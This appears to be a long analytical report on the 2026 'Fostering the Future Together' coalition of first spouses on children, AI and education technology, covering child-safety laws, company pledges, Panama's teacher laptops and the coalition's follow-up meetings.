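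The Act is a real improvement for a teenager whose classmates are sharing a fake nude of her, because she no longer depends on a company's goodwill. But 48 hours is long enough for an image to reach a whole school. She also has to find the image before she can request its removal, and a cropped or edited version may need a new request. Before the Act passed, civil liberties groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation warned that platforms in a hurry would remove lawful material and that people could abuse the process to silence critics.

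The Act also covers only one kind of harm. It does not help a child who is being groomed by an adult, cannot stop scrolling, or is getting dangerous advice from a chatbot. The last harm matters most for a coalition that wants children to use AI tutors.

### Guardrails or adoption?

Cobun Zweifel-Keegan predicted that the coalition would shift attention from guardrails to new technology, partly because its documents treat AI and robotics mainly as ways to encourage curiosity and digital skills. He described safety protocols as "one ingredient in a much larger recipe" for careers and national competitiveness, and thought this matched the administration's wider policy. He also noted that, apart from the Take It Down Act, American proposals on online safety were stalled by growing disagreement.

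The organisers have always presented children's access to technology and their safety online as joint aims. On the coalition's page, the White House promises advanced technology for children "while also protecting them from online dangers". The first lady called safety "always paramount" at the roundtable, and later wrote in her Fox News article that she had advised Americans on cyberbullying, digital security and "tech safety" since 2017.

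Her opening speech is better evidence for Zweifel-Keegan's view. The text the White House published covers access, skills, partnerships and the economy, and does not mention safety, risk or online harm. The Washington Times reported that she made a challenge to prevent harm. She may have added this as she spoke, or the newspaper may have taken it from the coalition's stated goals.

On the second day, however, she asked members to "draft groundbreaking legislation to protect our children", according to the White House. That request goes further than any of the six commitments suggested on the coalition's page, because a law can compel a company to act. She did not say what such a law should contain.

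Zweifel-Keegan was therefore mostly right about the host. But he wrote before the summit and could not have known how many guests would speak about safety. Although the robot got most of the publicity, many of them used their speeches to ask for limits, laws and safer design.

A school that introduces a good tool for reporting abuse advances both technology adoption and child safety. The two aims conflict when a product succeeds by holding children's attention, because every extra hour with a chatbot looks like progress on adoption but may be bad for the child. The coalition has published no rule for deciding which aim comes first in such a case.

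### The companies' own record

Nine months before the summit, in a message to an FTC workshop called "The Attention Economy: How Big Tech Firms Exploit Children and Hurt Families", Melania Trump promised to "lean on tech executives in the private sector to do their part" (White House, *First Lady Melania Trump’s Message to Federal Trade Commission*, 2025). At the roundtable she called Meta, Google, OpenAI, X and four others "best-in-class companies". Three sets of cases make that praise seem too generous.

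The earliest was the FTC's own inquiry into companion chatbots, which imitate a friend or confidant. On 11 September 2025, twelve days before the first lady announced the coalition, the agency ordered seven companies to provide information: Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, its owner Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. It asked how they tested their chatbots for harm to children, enforced age limits, informed parents and made money from users' attention. The agency issued the orders under its power to conduct studies, so it was not accusing the companies of breaking the law.

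OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT later that month. Meta announced controls for its AI characters in October, and in January 2026 it said it would suspend teenagers' access to them until a new version was ready. Outside pressure almost certainly contributed to these changes, but it is hard to tell how much of it came from the inquiry, because both companies also faced lawsuits or bad publicity over children's conversations with chatbots.

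Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, caused a much more public scandal. Around the end of 2025, users of X found that it would edit photographs to put people, including children, in bikinis or otherwise undress them. In January 2026, the British regulator Ofcom, California's attorney general and the European Commission each opened an investigation. xAI was among the companies that attended the summit at the State Department two months later.

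X responded in January by stopping Grok from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothes. Musk said that anyone using Grok to make illegal images would "suffer consequences", according to Mike Masnick of the technology blog Techdirt. Police have since arrested several people for making child abuse material with Grok, in some cases after X reported them. In July xAI sued a user, while itself facing lawsuits from people who hold the company responsible. Punishing users is right, but a user can only make such an image if the company's system allows it.

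Two juries found against Meta during the summit. On 24 March a jury in New Mexico found that Meta had misled the public about how safe its platforms were for children, and set penalties of $375 million. The next day a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and Google's YouTube had designed their products negligently and failed to warn of the dangers. It awarded $6 million to a young woman who had used both services since childhood. Meta disagreed with both verdicts and said it would appeal in New Mexico. Google said the Los Angeles jury had misunderstood YouTube, which it called a streaming platform rather than social media.

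These cases probably don't mean the companies should have stayed away. Delegates who wanted safer platforms needed to talk to the people who run them, and an inquiry or a verdict open to appeal is not final proof of guilt. The products also differ. A court's findings about Instagram have little bearing on Google's classroom software, and none of the cases described here concerned Adobe, Zoom or Palantir.

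The objection is stronger when applied to the terms on which the companies took part. The White House published no safety standard that a supplier had to meet before offering its products to member countries. It presented the companies to foreign governments as the best of their kind, at an event where one of the four subjects was protection from online harm. No published account describes a delegate asking Meta about the verdicts or xAI about Grok, although someone may have done so at the closed lunch.

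A small country with few specialists may rely on the White House's recommendation instead of properly assessing the products before accepting them, as a rich country can. The people making the recommendation therefore had a duty to mention the legal trouble.

### Voluntary promises and binding rules

Coalition members face no penalty for breaking their commitments. Governments that wanted more certainty have passed laws aimed at the companies.

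| Measure | Who must act | What they must do | Maximum penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coalition commitments | First spouses, with their governments | Whatever each has promised | None |
| Take It Down Act's platform duty | Services where users post content | Remove reported intimate images within 48 hours | $53,088 per violation |
| Australia's minimum age | Major social media platforms | Take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from having accounts | A$49.5 million |

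Australia's rule, which took effect on 10 December 2025, makes platforms alone responsible for compliance. Neither children nor their parents face a penalty. In January 2026 the government reported that platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts belonging to under-16s. No voluntary promise made at the summit is likely to produce a change that large so quickly.

The figure measures compliance and does not show that children became safer or happier. One child can have several accounts, lie about her age on a new one, or watch videos without logging in. Researchers will need to compare children's sleep, mood and experience of abuse before and after the rule. Meta has complied but argued that app stores should check ages instead, which would move much of the work to Apple and Google.

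France was considering a similar limit when Brigitte Macron came to Washington. A bill on children and social media was on the agenda of the upper house of its parliament, the Sénat (2026), for 31 March, six days after the roundtable. The bill's first article would ban social networks for under-15s, according to a Sénat report. In February President Macron had made protecting children from AI and online abuse a priority of France's G7 presidency. He argued that children should not be exposed online to what the law forbids offline, according to Bloomberg's *Macron Says Social Media Curbs for Youth Will Be G-7 Priority* (2026).

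This put the French guest at odds with her host's government, which, according to Bloomberg's *Macron Says Social Media’s Free Speech Arguments Are ‘Bullshit’* (2026), had criticised European plans for such bans. A member that followed the first lady's advice to legislate for children could therefore face objections from the Trump administration, especially if the law restricted American companies.

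Coalition members also disagreed about bans. As soon as she got home, Mirabela Grădinaru of Romania told a television interviewer, "We cannot follow the French model, there must be a balance," according to BTA's *Romania's First Lady* (2026). She wanted experts, parents and the wider public to discuss any restriction first. That is reasonable, but such consultation can take years, and children would keep using the platforms in the meantime.

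A binding rule can also be too broad. Minnesota's law against nudification technology goes further than the Take It Down Act, which bans publishing the resulting images. In July xAI sued to block the Minnesota law as unconstitutional. Masnick, who thinks Grok deserves public shame, agreed with the company that the law was far too broad and probably violated the right to free speech. If the courts agree, Minnesota will have to write a new law.

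Coalition members have a simpler way to protect children from the tools on offer, because they can set conditions for accepting a tool without passing a new law. A government could refuse even a free AI tutor until the supplier had let independent experts test it with questions children typically ask, including those about self-harm and sex. It could also put rules on pupils' data in the contract and cancel the deal if the company broke them. These steps would not make Instagram or X any safer.

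## What did countries and companies promise, and what has been delivered?

The summit does not appear to have produced a joint declaration, a shared budget, numerical targets or a public register of pledges. Most countries presented work they were already doing. The companies made their main offers around the UN General Assembly in September 2026, when the White House put their contributions at more than $23 million. The clearest case of delivery is a programme that gives AI laptops to teachers in Panama, but the Panamanian government paid for the laptops and had begun handing them out before Intel announced its part at the coalition's September events.

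### No declaration and no list of pledges

After the first day, the White House published a short statement and the text of the first lady's speech. She had asked each member to commit to a meeting, a study or a partnership, but her office did not say who had agreed to do what.

A declaration would have given the members an agreed purpose in writing and journalists something to ask about a year later, although it would not have been binding and such texts are often vague.

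The lack of a register matters more, because members are supposed to make public commitments. The coalition had 57 members by September, so there should be at least 57 commitments, but anyone who wants to check them has to search for speeches and press releases in dozens of countries. The White House's page for the coalition offers each member country a branding package but doesn't list what the countries have promised.

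The White House's *Major Organizations Commit to Supporting AI Education* (2025) lists plans for American schools, as described by the companies and other groups that made them. Zoom promised $5 million over three years, so in 2028 anyone can ask whether it spent the money. HP's entry is less useful as a pledge because part of it describes teachers the company had already trained.

A register for the coalition could be just as simple. It would need to list who made each promise, when it is due, who pays and what has happened since. One official could keep it up to date.

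### What the countries promised in March

Official accounts and news reports describe the programmes of about ten delegations in some detail. Few of the delegations' statements were new promises, and only France gave a future date.

| Country | Main measures in the March speeches | New or existing? | Date or number |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Morocco | Stronger online protection platforms, broader digital literacy programmes, help for other African countries | New, or an expansion | None |
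| France | A phone ban in schools, compulsory classes on social media | Government policy | September 2026, for the phone ban |
| Panama | A law against cybercrime affecting children, a bill on harmful social media content | Existing law, pending bill | 2025, for the law |
| Ukraine | Online platforms for schools and kindergartens | Existing | A quarter of educational institutions, 35 kindergartens |
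| Dominican Republic | Robotics and English programmes, teacher training | Existing | Hundreds of thousands of students |
| Saint Kitts and Nevis | A laptop for each student | Existing, after a lapse | None |
| Bangladesh | Tablets for teachers, digital lessons | Existing | None |
| Belize | Wider digital access for children | Existing | None |

Morocco came closest to making a pledge for the coalition itself, but Princess Lalla Hasnaa gave no baseline or target. Her government could therefore keep the promise by adding one course and improving a website.

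Belize was more typical. Its Special Envoy for the Development of Families and Children reported no new commitment from Rossana Briceño, and the coalition's rules do not require one.

The existing programmes would almost certainly have continued without the summit, so they do not show that the coalition changed anything. There is still a reasonable case for accepting them, because a programme already in the national budget is more likely to survive than one created for a summit speech, and other members can copy a programme that is already working.

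According to the White House's *The Republic of Korea Joins First Lady Melania Trump's Fostering the Future* (2025), South Korea joined the coalition in October 2025 through a Technology Prosperity Deal with the United States, the first agreement of its kind for the coalition. A deal between governments usually carries more weight than a speech by a leader's spouse, because ministries have to act on it. South Korea also reached an understanding on American tariffs that week, so it had trade reasons to please Washington.

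### Six partners or nine?

The White House published no specific company offers in March. They came in September, at events in New York on two consecutive days.

On 21 September Charity Wallace, the US special envoy, spoke at the annual summit of Concordia, a non-profit that brings governments and companies together. Representatives of Google and Intel joined her, along with Diani Prince-Drew of Saint Kitts and Nevis. According to Concordia's summary, Wallace said nine private partners had made announcements earlier that day, involving more than 20 countries. The next day Melania Trump named six partners: Adobe, Amazon, Google, Intel, Starlink and Zoom.

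The six on the first lady's list were probably among the nine partners Wallace counted, since Google and Intel described their offers on the Monday and were on the list on the Tuesday. That would leave three partners who have not been publicly named. IANS reported that Apple's Tim Cook and PayPal's chief executive, Enrique Lores, attended the first lady's gathering, but neither company was on her list, and their attendance doesn't show that either company pledged anything. Wallace may have counted smaller offers that the first lady left out.

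Concordia put the total at more than 30 private partners, so even if nine took part in that day's announcements, over two-thirds did not.

The group had also changed since the spring. Of the eight companies the White House had named before the summit, only Adobe, Google and Zoom were among the six. Some of the other five (Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Palantir and xAI) could be among the three unnamed companies. The newer group suits poor schools better in one respect, because it includes Intel, which makes computer chips, and Starlink, which provides internet connections.

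### How much is $23 million?

Sina Finance's *亚马逊、英特尔、谷歌携手梅拉尼娅·特朗普推动教育项目* (2026) reported on 30 September that the six companies had promised more than $23 million for educational support, learning tools and technical guidance for children around the world. The total comes from a statement the White House sent by email.

It is unclear how much of this is cash. Technology companies often value donated software at its normal selling price, although an extra licence costs them very little. A country that receives "$1 million" in licences may get something useful, but it cannot use them to pay for electricity or teachers. The total may also include earlier pledges, such as the $5 million that Zoom had promised for American schools.

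Divided equally among 57 members, $23 million would come to about $400,000 each. Panama alone spent more than that total on laptops for its teachers, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, takes in about $23 million every half hour.

The sum could still do some good if the companies concentrated it. AI tutoring in Tennessee cost about $15 per pupil per year, and at that price the sum would pay for about 1.5 million pupils for one year. That would cover every schoolchild in several of the smallest member countries, but only a small fraction of those in Bangladesh or Nigeria.

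### Intel and Panama's teachers

Intel announced commitments in Egypt, Ghana, Israel, Kenya, Malaysia, Panama, Poland, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam. It said it wanted students to create technology rather than only consume it. Israel, Poland, South Korea and the Emirates are fairly rich, and Intel named none of the poorest countries that Melania Trump greeted in March, such as Burundi, Malawi and Sierra Leone. Intel has factories in Israel, Malaysia and Vietnam, so its choices may partly reflect where it already does business.

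Concordia's summary gives a number for only one of the ten, Panama. According to the summary, Intel is training 50,000 teachers there in applied AI and "providing" AI PCs, which can run AI programs on the device itself. Panama ordered 54,000 laptops to equip all its state-school teachers. If that is one laptop per teacher, the training would reach about 93% of them.

Panama's government bought the 54,000 laptops that Intel was described as "providing", at no charge to teachers. It paid $26.6 million, or about $493 each, according to Panamá América's *Panamá invierte $26.6 millones en 54,000 computadoras con IA para docentes* (2026). The source of funding for the training has not been made public. Intel may be donating the training, or the government may have bought it with the laptops.

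The programme was also well under way before the September announcement. Día Día's *Maestros del sector público acceden a la IA para transformar la enseñanza* (2026) reported that on 3 August Carlos Rebellón, who handles government policy for Intel in Latin America, described the laptops and the training to the news agency EFE. Día Día's *Panamá invierte 26,6 millones de dólares en 54.000 portátiles con IA* (2026) reported that the next day Panamanian officials said 1,839 teachers had their laptops and half the teaching force had received AI training.

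If the officials meant the same training as Intel, 27,000 (half of 54,000) of the 50,000 teachers in Intel's commitment had taken it seven weeks before the company presented that commitment in New York.

The accounts differ on who these teachers are. Rebellón spoke of training secondary teachers, and *Maestros del sector público de Panamá acceden a la IA* (Fonseca, 2026) also describes the recipients as secondary teachers. But training 50,000 of the 54,000 state teachers would mean including most of those in primary schools. Intel may have started with secondary schools and widened the programme later.

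Delivery seems to have sped up in the autumn. On 8 October, Panamá América's *Panamá entrega a docentes computadoras con IA que funcionan sin internet* (2026) reported that Panama had become the first country to equip all its state teachers with computers that run AI offline. To get from 1,839 laptops to 54,000 in 65 days, the ministry would have needed to hand out about 800 a day, including weekends. Schools across the country could have done this by distributing them at the same time, but the newspaper may have counted laptops the government had bought rather than those teachers had received. Delivery figures for each province would show which is true.

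According to the same article, a project by the company ISGroup saved the state $45.1 million. If that figure is based on a more expensive purchase, that purchase would have cost almost $72 million, or about $1,330 per laptop. A government ordering 54,000 laptops could probably have negotiated a lower price, so the true saving may be smaller.

In December, Rebellón said that Panama was not late to AI education, citing the offline machines and the plan for teachers (Panamá América, *Panamá no llega tarde a la educación con inteligencia artificial*, 2026). He has an obvious interest in saying so, but equipping teachers first is sensible, because teachers guided the pupils' use of AI in the successful trials in Nigeria and Sierra Leone. The figures so far cover machines and trained teachers, not what pupils have learned.

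### Google's $4 million

Google is giving $4 million to Digital Promise, an American education non-profit, to provide free AI training for educators around the world. Concordia's summary gives no end date or target number of teachers.

Four million dollars would come to about $74 for each of Panama's 54,000 state teachers, enough for a short course with a human instructor. It would come to less than six cents for each of the world's more than 70 million school teachers. Digital Promise could still reach many of them online, where adding a student costs almost nothing, but people often abandon free online courses. The number of teachers who finish and use what they learned will therefore be more informative than the number who enrol.

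Google also described an AI "patient tutor" that asks guiding questions instead of giving answers. This sounds much like the Guided Learning feature that Google researchers tested in Sierra Leone in late 2025, so the product probably existed before the summit.

Other programmes in Google's presentation were mainly for adults and had little to do with children abroad. More than 400 universities count Google's AI certificates towards degrees, and the company is investing in libraries, rural community colleges, and apprenticeships for electricians and plumbers.

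| Offer | Who pays | What is free, and for how long | Under way before September? | Known delivery by early December |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Laptops in Panama | Panamanian government, $26.6 million | Laptops, for teachers | Yes | 1,839 by 4 August; all state teachers by 8 October, according to Panamá América |
| Intel's training in Panama | Not public | Not public | Yes | About half the teaching force by 4 August |
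| Intel's work in nine other countries | Not public | Not public | Unclear | None known |
| Google's grant to Digital Promise | Google, $4 million | Training for teachers, no end date given | Unclear | None known |
| Adobe, Amazon, Starlink and Zoom | The companies, as part of the $23 million | Not public | Unclear | None known |

The blanks in the last column do not mean the companies have broken their promises. The companies made the announcements less than three months ago, and a ministry may need longer than that just to agree a contract.

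### What could poorer countries gain?

Speakers at Concordia pointed out that in some places one teacher may have 100 students. No teacher can read 100 essays every night, but a program could give each student some feedback and show the teacher which mistakes were most common. A small or poor country could not afford to develop such a program itself, so even a limited free offer could save it a great deal of money.

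The speakers also worried about talented children in schools without an internet connection. They gave the example of a 17-year-old in India who made a cheap app that helped farmers use less fertiliser and grow more. One success is weak evidence of what most pupils would do with a connection, but it is a reminder that schools can benefit from technology in ways other than AI tutoring.

Laptops that run AI offline could especially suit remote schools, which would not have to pay for an internet connection or wait for one. But a model small enough to run on a $493 laptop will usually make more mistakes than the large models in data centres. Each laptop also needs electricity, repairs and eventually a replacement. If the laptops last five years, Panama will have to spend about $5.3 million a year to keep its teachers equipped. Malawi would find it much harder to equip its teachers, since one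 laptop costs roughly as much as the country produces per person in a year.

Prince-Drew told the Concordia audience that her country was not asking for a handout. "We're simply looking for partnership," she said. The two differ partly in bargaining power. A partner can choose between products, ask for changes and refuse a bad offer, while the recipient of a donation usually takes what the donor has. On its own, Saint Kitts and Nevis has very little bargaining power with Google.

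### Would schools become dependent on their suppliers?

Free software can become expensive to leave. Suppose a ministry accepts free licences for three years. Teachers write their lessons in the program, pupils learn its menus, and the schools store several years of marks and homework in it. If the company then starts to charge, the ministry must either pay or move everything to another system, and the company knows this when it sets the price.

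Google used to give schools and universities unlimited free online storage. In 2021 it announced a limit of 100 terabytes, shared across each institution. That is plenty for most schools, but large universities had to delete files or pay for more. Google had not promised to keep storage unlimited forever, and nothing in the coalition's published rules would stop a supplier from making a similar change.

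Starlink would create a different kind of dependence. Many remote schools would have no other internet provider, so they would lose their online lessons if the government stopped paying for the subscription or fell out with the company.

Panama may have benefited from buying its laptops outright, because Intel cannot take them back or start charging for them in 2029. Panama will still need software updates, but if the laptops can run other companies' AI programs, the ministry can change AI suppliers without replacing them.

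Governments that accept donations can protect themselves by asking for a contract that sets a maximum price after the free period, lets them export lessons and marks in a common format, and requires at least a year's notice of any change. An honest supplier could accept these terms with little difficulty, so a ministry would have good reason to consider other suppliers if a company refused them.

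IBTimes UK's *Nearly 60 Nations Back Melania Trump Tech Coalition Funded by Corporate Giants* (2026) also objected that the first lady was giving "Big Tech" a role in classrooms while relying on companies targeted by her own safety law, the Take It Down Act. The Act does cover Google's YouTube and Amazon's video site Twitch, but it does not target all six partners, since Intel makes chips and internet providers such as Starlink are exempt. For Google and Amazon, the conflict of interest is a reason to get independent advice, though it does not make their software bad.

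### Who would hold the pupils' data?

An AI tutor can collect more sensitive information than an ordinary school database. Besides names and marks, it may record every mistake a child makes and anything she tells it about her family or her mood. If the program runs in a company's data centre, the company receives all of this. The data may also leave the country, and the CLOUD Act, a 2018 American law, lets US authorities demand data that American companies store abroad.

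Under Intel's approach, the AI PCs in Panama keep student data "secure on the device", according to Concordia. This is an advantage over an online service, because a company cannot misuse or lose an essay it never receives. But the protection covers only programs that run on the laptop. A teacher who pastes an essay into an online chatbot sends it to the chatbot's owner, and teachers will be tempted to do so whenever the online version gives better answers.

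Children's data can also be lost when a laptop is stolen. Thieves will take some of the 54,000 machines, and each could hold the records of dozens of children. The ministry can reduce the risk by encrypting the files, so that a thief cannot read them without the password, and by telling teachers to delete old records. It should also ask independent specialists to check Intel's privacy claim. They could use one of the laptops for ordinary school work and record everything it sends over the internet. The test would take a few days, and other governments could consult the results before accepting similar machines.

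## What meetings followed the summit?

The coalition appears to have next met in September 2026, six months after the Washington summit, when Melania Trump gathered its members in New York. Within seven days in November, three members hosted their own events in Saint Kitts and Nevis, the Philippines and Poland. Trump plans another meeting for the G20 summit in Miami on 14 December. Most accounts of these meetings come from the hosts or their offices, and none mentions a joint decision.

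| Meeting | Date in 2026 | Host | Known guests | Main subjects | Known result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New York | 22 September | Melania Trump | First spouses and other representatives, company executives | Access to technology, learning to use it well | Six company partners and four events announced |
| Saint Kitts | 13 November | Diani Prince-Drew | Regional leaders, educators, technology experts | Internet connections, school facilities, trained teachers | None |
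| Manila | Probably 15 to 17 November | Liza Araneta-Marcos | Spouses of Southeast Asian leaders | The four topics of the March summit | None |
| Warsaw | 18 and 19 November | Marta Nawrocka | Delegates from Lithuania, Romania and the United States, Polish officials | Protection from online harm | None |
| Miami | Planned for 14 December | Melania Trump | Spouses of G20 leaders | Education and technology | Not yet held |

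### From 45 countries to 60

Melania Trump's office counted 45 nations in the coalition in March and 57 in September. In November she told the Warsaw conference by video that 60 states had formally joined, according to Nasz Dziennik's *Melania Trump o zaangażowaniu Polski na rzecz dzieci* (2026). The Ukrainian magazine Focus still gave the total as 57 on 8 December in *Від першої леді до світової дипломатії* (2026), but it was probably repeating the September figure.

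The coalition may have gained fewer than 12 members between March and September. The White House gave 45 as both the number of nations it expected in Washington and the number of coalition members, although a country could join without sending anyone. South Korea had joined in October 2025, but the first lady did not greet it in March. The 43 places she greeted, plus the United States, Saudi Arabia and South Korea, make 46, so the official figure probably left out at least one member. If the coalition had 48 members in March, for example, it gained nine by September.

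The later rise from 57 to 60 is easier to accept because both figures seem to be member counts. The first lady does not appear to have named the three newcomers.

### The lunch in New York

The September gathering was a lunch on the 22nd, alongside the 81st session of the UN General Assembly, according to *U.S. First Lady Melania Trump Hosts “Fostering the Future Together” Luncheon* (Medina, 2026). IANS named nine of the countries whose leaders or representatives Melania Trump welcomed. Four had been on her list in March: Poland, Ukraine, the United Arab Emirates and Panama. The other five were Britain, Canada, South Korea, the Philippines and Türkiye.

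Britain and Canada were two of the eleven large countries missing in March. Their attendance at the lunch raised the number of G7 countries that had taken some part in the coalition's meetings from two to four. But it is unclear whom either country sent, and attending a lunch does not prove that a country has joined the coalition or promised anything.

Melania Trump's speech was closer to her guests' views than her March speeches had been. She said that "access alone is not empowerment" and that children needed to learn to use the tools wisely. Rossana Briceño of Belize, Prince-Drew and Nawrocka had made much the same point in Washington.

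She remained enthusiastic about technology in general. Her examples of science fiction that had become part of ordinary life included AI, video calling, self-driving vehicles and biometric identification, which recognises people by their faces or fingerprints. Biometric identification is a sensitive subject in schools, and in 2019 Sweden's data protection authority fined a municipality for using face recognition to record pupils' attendance.

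Besides the new company partners, she announced four events for the rest of the year, in Miami, Manila, Poland and the Caribbean. At the March summit, she had given members a choice between hosting a regional meeting and doing other work, such as a research study. Only three of the 57 members had hosted events, but all three did so within two months.

The New York, Manila and Miami events each take place in the same city and week as a larger diplomatic meeting. This is practical for a coalition whose members pay their own travel costs, because many of the spouses would be there anyway. It also makes attendance a weaker sign of interest in the coalition, since a first lady at the New York lunch may have been in the city to accompany her husband to the General Assembly, whereas one who flew to Saint Kitts for the day had probably come for the coalition.

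### Connections and teachers in Saint Kitts

Prince-Drew opened the Caribbean Summit at the St Kitts Marriott Resort on 13 November. A government press release, carried in SKNVibes' *Mrs. Prince-Drew calls for greater investment in digital education and innovation* (2026), describes a one-day meeting of regional leaders, educators, technology experts and development partners. The release does not name the guests, so it is unclear whether the other Caribbean countries that sent delegations in March, such as Belize and Antigua and Barbuda, took part.

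In Washington, Prince-Drew had said that access alone was not enough. At home, she said schools also needed a reliable internet connection, suitable facilities and properly trained teachers. She called for sustained investment in digital education but is not reported to have proposed an amount or said who should pay.

A free software licence would provide none of these. Starlink and Google are both coalition partners. Starlink could supply connections and Google is paying for teacher training, but neither is known to have made a specific offer to Saint Kitts and Nevis.

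Prince-Drew also argued that technology could help small island states overcome limited resources, small markets and the distances between them. An island with only five pupils who want to study advanced physics may not be able to justify hiring a teacher for them, but several islands could share one online.

She supported her case with examples from her own country. She mentioned the laptop programme and the robotics association's health project, both of which she had described in Washington, as well as tablets for learning and investment in technical and vocational education. Students from the AI Encoding Club at Clarence Fitzroy Bryant College had won regional recognition at the 2026 STEM Olympiad for using AI to teach people about money.

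Prince-Drew hoped the discussions would lead to practical commitments. The government issued its account on the day of the opening ceremony, too early to report any, and none appears to have become public since. The islands could have agreed to buy internet service together or to share a teacher-training course, modest decisions that others could check a year later.

### The Philippine event during the ASEAN summit

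Liza Araneta-Marcos, the Philippine first lady, said she was asked to bring the initiative to Manila after attending the New York lunch. Her event was to be part of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) summit, according to *Liza advances child protection* (Ayeng, 2026). In October she prepared for it with government agencies and the Child Protection Network, a Philippine non-profit that helps abused children. Marc Beckman, Melania Trump's senior adviser, joined them, so the American first lady's office was involved in the planning.

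The exact date of the event is uncertain. The ASEAN summit opened on 15 November, according to *President Marcos urges Asean unity amid global challenges* (Flores, 2026), and Araneta-Marcos left for China on the 18th. In a Facebook post, she thanked the "ASEAN spouses and partners" who had attended but did not list them.

*Filipino heritage takes center stage* (Ayeng, 2026) reports that guests at a separate social programme that week included the spouses of the leaders of Laos, Malaysia and Thailand, as well as Brazil's first lady, who spent an afternoon looking at Filipino crafts, fashion and music. Some of them probably also attended the coalition's event. If so, it reached a region that had been absent in March, when Melania Trump greeted no Southeast Asian countries.

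The agenda covered the same four topics as the Washington working session: AI in education, edtech tools, online child protection and digital skills. *Next stop for FL* (Ayeng, 2026) reported that the guests discussed how to widen children's access to technology while protecting them from online threats, cyberbullying and harmful content. Araneta-Marcos said children "should never have to navigate" the digital future alone, much as Sara Netanyahu had argued in March.

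Child protection is urgent in the Philippines, which has long been one of the main places where adults sexually abuse children on live video for paying viewers abroad. Police and banks can trace some of these crimes through the payments, often across several countries. First spouses from neighbouring countries could use their meeting to press their governments to cooperate on these cases, but it is not known whether they discussed the subject.

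In October, Araneta-Marcos had described her work as "turning the conversation into action". The only known actions so far are the planning meeting and the event itself. A law, a school programme or a new police unit would be more convincing evidence of action.

### Online harm in Warsaw

Poland's conference, "Their Future. Our Responsibility", had the clearest connection to the March summit. Adam Andruszkiewicz, deputy head of the Polish president's office, said it fulfilled pledges made during Nawrocka's visit to the United States and her meeting with Melania Trump, according to Nasz Dziennik's *Ich przyszłość. Nasza odpowiedzialność* (2026).

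Reports of Nawrocka's speech in March do not mention a promise to hold a conference, so she may have made the promise in private. Poland took a concrete step within eight months, and its officials publicly linked that step to the summit. However, holding a conference is easier than reducing the number of children whom strangers or classmates harm online.

The conference opened at the Presidential Palace on 18 November with a day of expert discussions on cybersecurity, education and hate speech. An international round table followed on the 19th. The announced guests included Diana Nausėdienė of Lithuania, Mirabela Grădinaru of Romania and Charity Wallace, the American special envoy. Melania Trump had greeted 15 European countries in March, so if few others came, turnout was small for a European regional meeting.

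The Polish guests may have mattered more because they included officials who, unlike most first spouses, can investigate crimes, inspect public bodies or propose changes to the law. Nasz Dziennik's *Bezpieczeństwo dzieci w przestrzeni cyfrowej* (2026) lists the children's ombudsman, the president of the state audit office, the chair of the broadcasting council, the chair of parliament's digital committee and a senior officer from the police cybercrime bureau.

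Andruszkiewicz said the aim was to find ways to improve education about internet safety and strengthen the state's ability to fight online threats. The president's office also wanted solutions that all parties could support. Such support would help President Karol Nawrocki because he and the government belong to rival political camps. He can veto the government's bills, but he needs a majority in parliament to pass his own.

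In her speech, Nawrocka said that parents needed to know where their children went, whom they talked to online and how those conversations made them feel. She warned about disinformation, manipulation, hateful comments and fake recordings, and added that the person on the other side of the screen is often a child too. Her foundation's "Hejt OFF" project teaches people to recognise and counter verbal abuse.

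Nawrocka wanted parents, teachers, online creators, public institutions and technology companies to work together, but said parents had a special responsibility. "We cannot shift responsibility for upbringing onto the state and officials," she said in Polish. In March she had asked more of the companies, urging developers to consider children's well-being.

Melania Trump's video message was optimistic, although the conference was mostly about danger. She called Poland's commitment inspiring and praised Europe's record of innovation, from the universities of Oxford, Paris, Cambridge and Kraków to the Industrial Revolution. She urged other countries to draw on this heritage to support the coalition's mission.

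### Why did the two regions choose different subjects?

The Caribbean summit dealt mainly with giving children good access to technology, and the Warsaw conference with protecting children who already have it. The difference largely reflects the hosts' circumstances. Most Polish schools already have fast internet and most Polish teenagers have a smartphone, so access is no longer the main problem there. Prince-Drew spoke for islands where a school may still lack a reliable connection or a teacher trained to use one.

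Both hosts addressed opportunities as well as protection. Prince-Drew said children needed "protection" as well as knowledge and opportunities, and the Warsaw programme included the benefits of modern educational tools. Nawrocka's emphasis had changed since Washington, where she had talked mostly about giving a child from a small town the same chances as one from a city.

Coalition members could benefit from this difference by sharing what they learn. Caribbean schools that connect more children to the internet will probably face the online dangers Nawrocka described, so it is better to train teachers in online safety before the laptops arrive.

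### Has the Miami event taken place?

The Miami event had not taken place by 8 December. Focus reported that an official announcement on 7 December set Melania Trump's speech for 12:15 p.m. on 14 December. Global Governance Media's *G20 USA The Miami Summit* (2026) lists that date as the first day of the two-day leaders' meeting of the G20, a group that includes most of the world's largest economies. She will speak to the spouses of the leaders who attend, but the White House has not published a list of names.

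This meeting could be the coalition's most important since March, because it gives the first lady access to the countries she has had most trouble attracting. Eleven large countries were missing from her list in March, and IANS named only two of them, Britain and Canada, among the guests in New York. The other nine, including China, India and Japan, belong to the G20.

Beckman told Fox News that she wanted to involve heads of state in the initiative, and that what happened at the G20 should change children's lives in the classroom. Presidents and prime ministers can fund a promise and direct ministries to carry it out, which their spouses usually cannot do. But a speech to the spouses does not put the coalition on the leaders' agenda. A mention in the leaders' final statement, or funding from even one large government, would be better evidence that Beckman's hope was realistic.

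On 10 November, the White House counted Miami among "four major international gatherings" due before the end of the year in *First Lady Melania Trump’s Fostering the Future Together Grows Its International Momentum* (2026). None of the four had happened yet.

### The first lady's programmes in American schools

Melania Trump also promoted AI in American schools throughout 2026, through programmes that ran alongside the coalition. There is no evidence that these programmes came from the coalition. The main one, the Presidential AI Challenge, originated in her husband's executive order of April 2025, five months before she announced the coalition.

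In June she hosted the winners of the first Challenge at the White House. More than 20,000 students had taken part, including some at American military schools overseas, according to IANS's *AI can transform society, says Melania Trump* (2026). That is a respectable number for a new competition, though fewer than one in 2,000 American schoolchildren. The projects covered subjects such as healthcare, nutrition and public safety.

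She told the winners to keep using AI "as a muse" and to protect America's lead in technology. She also predicted that AI would make social programmes more efficient and education more personal. She had made the same prediction about education in March, when describing "Plato", an imagined robot teacher.

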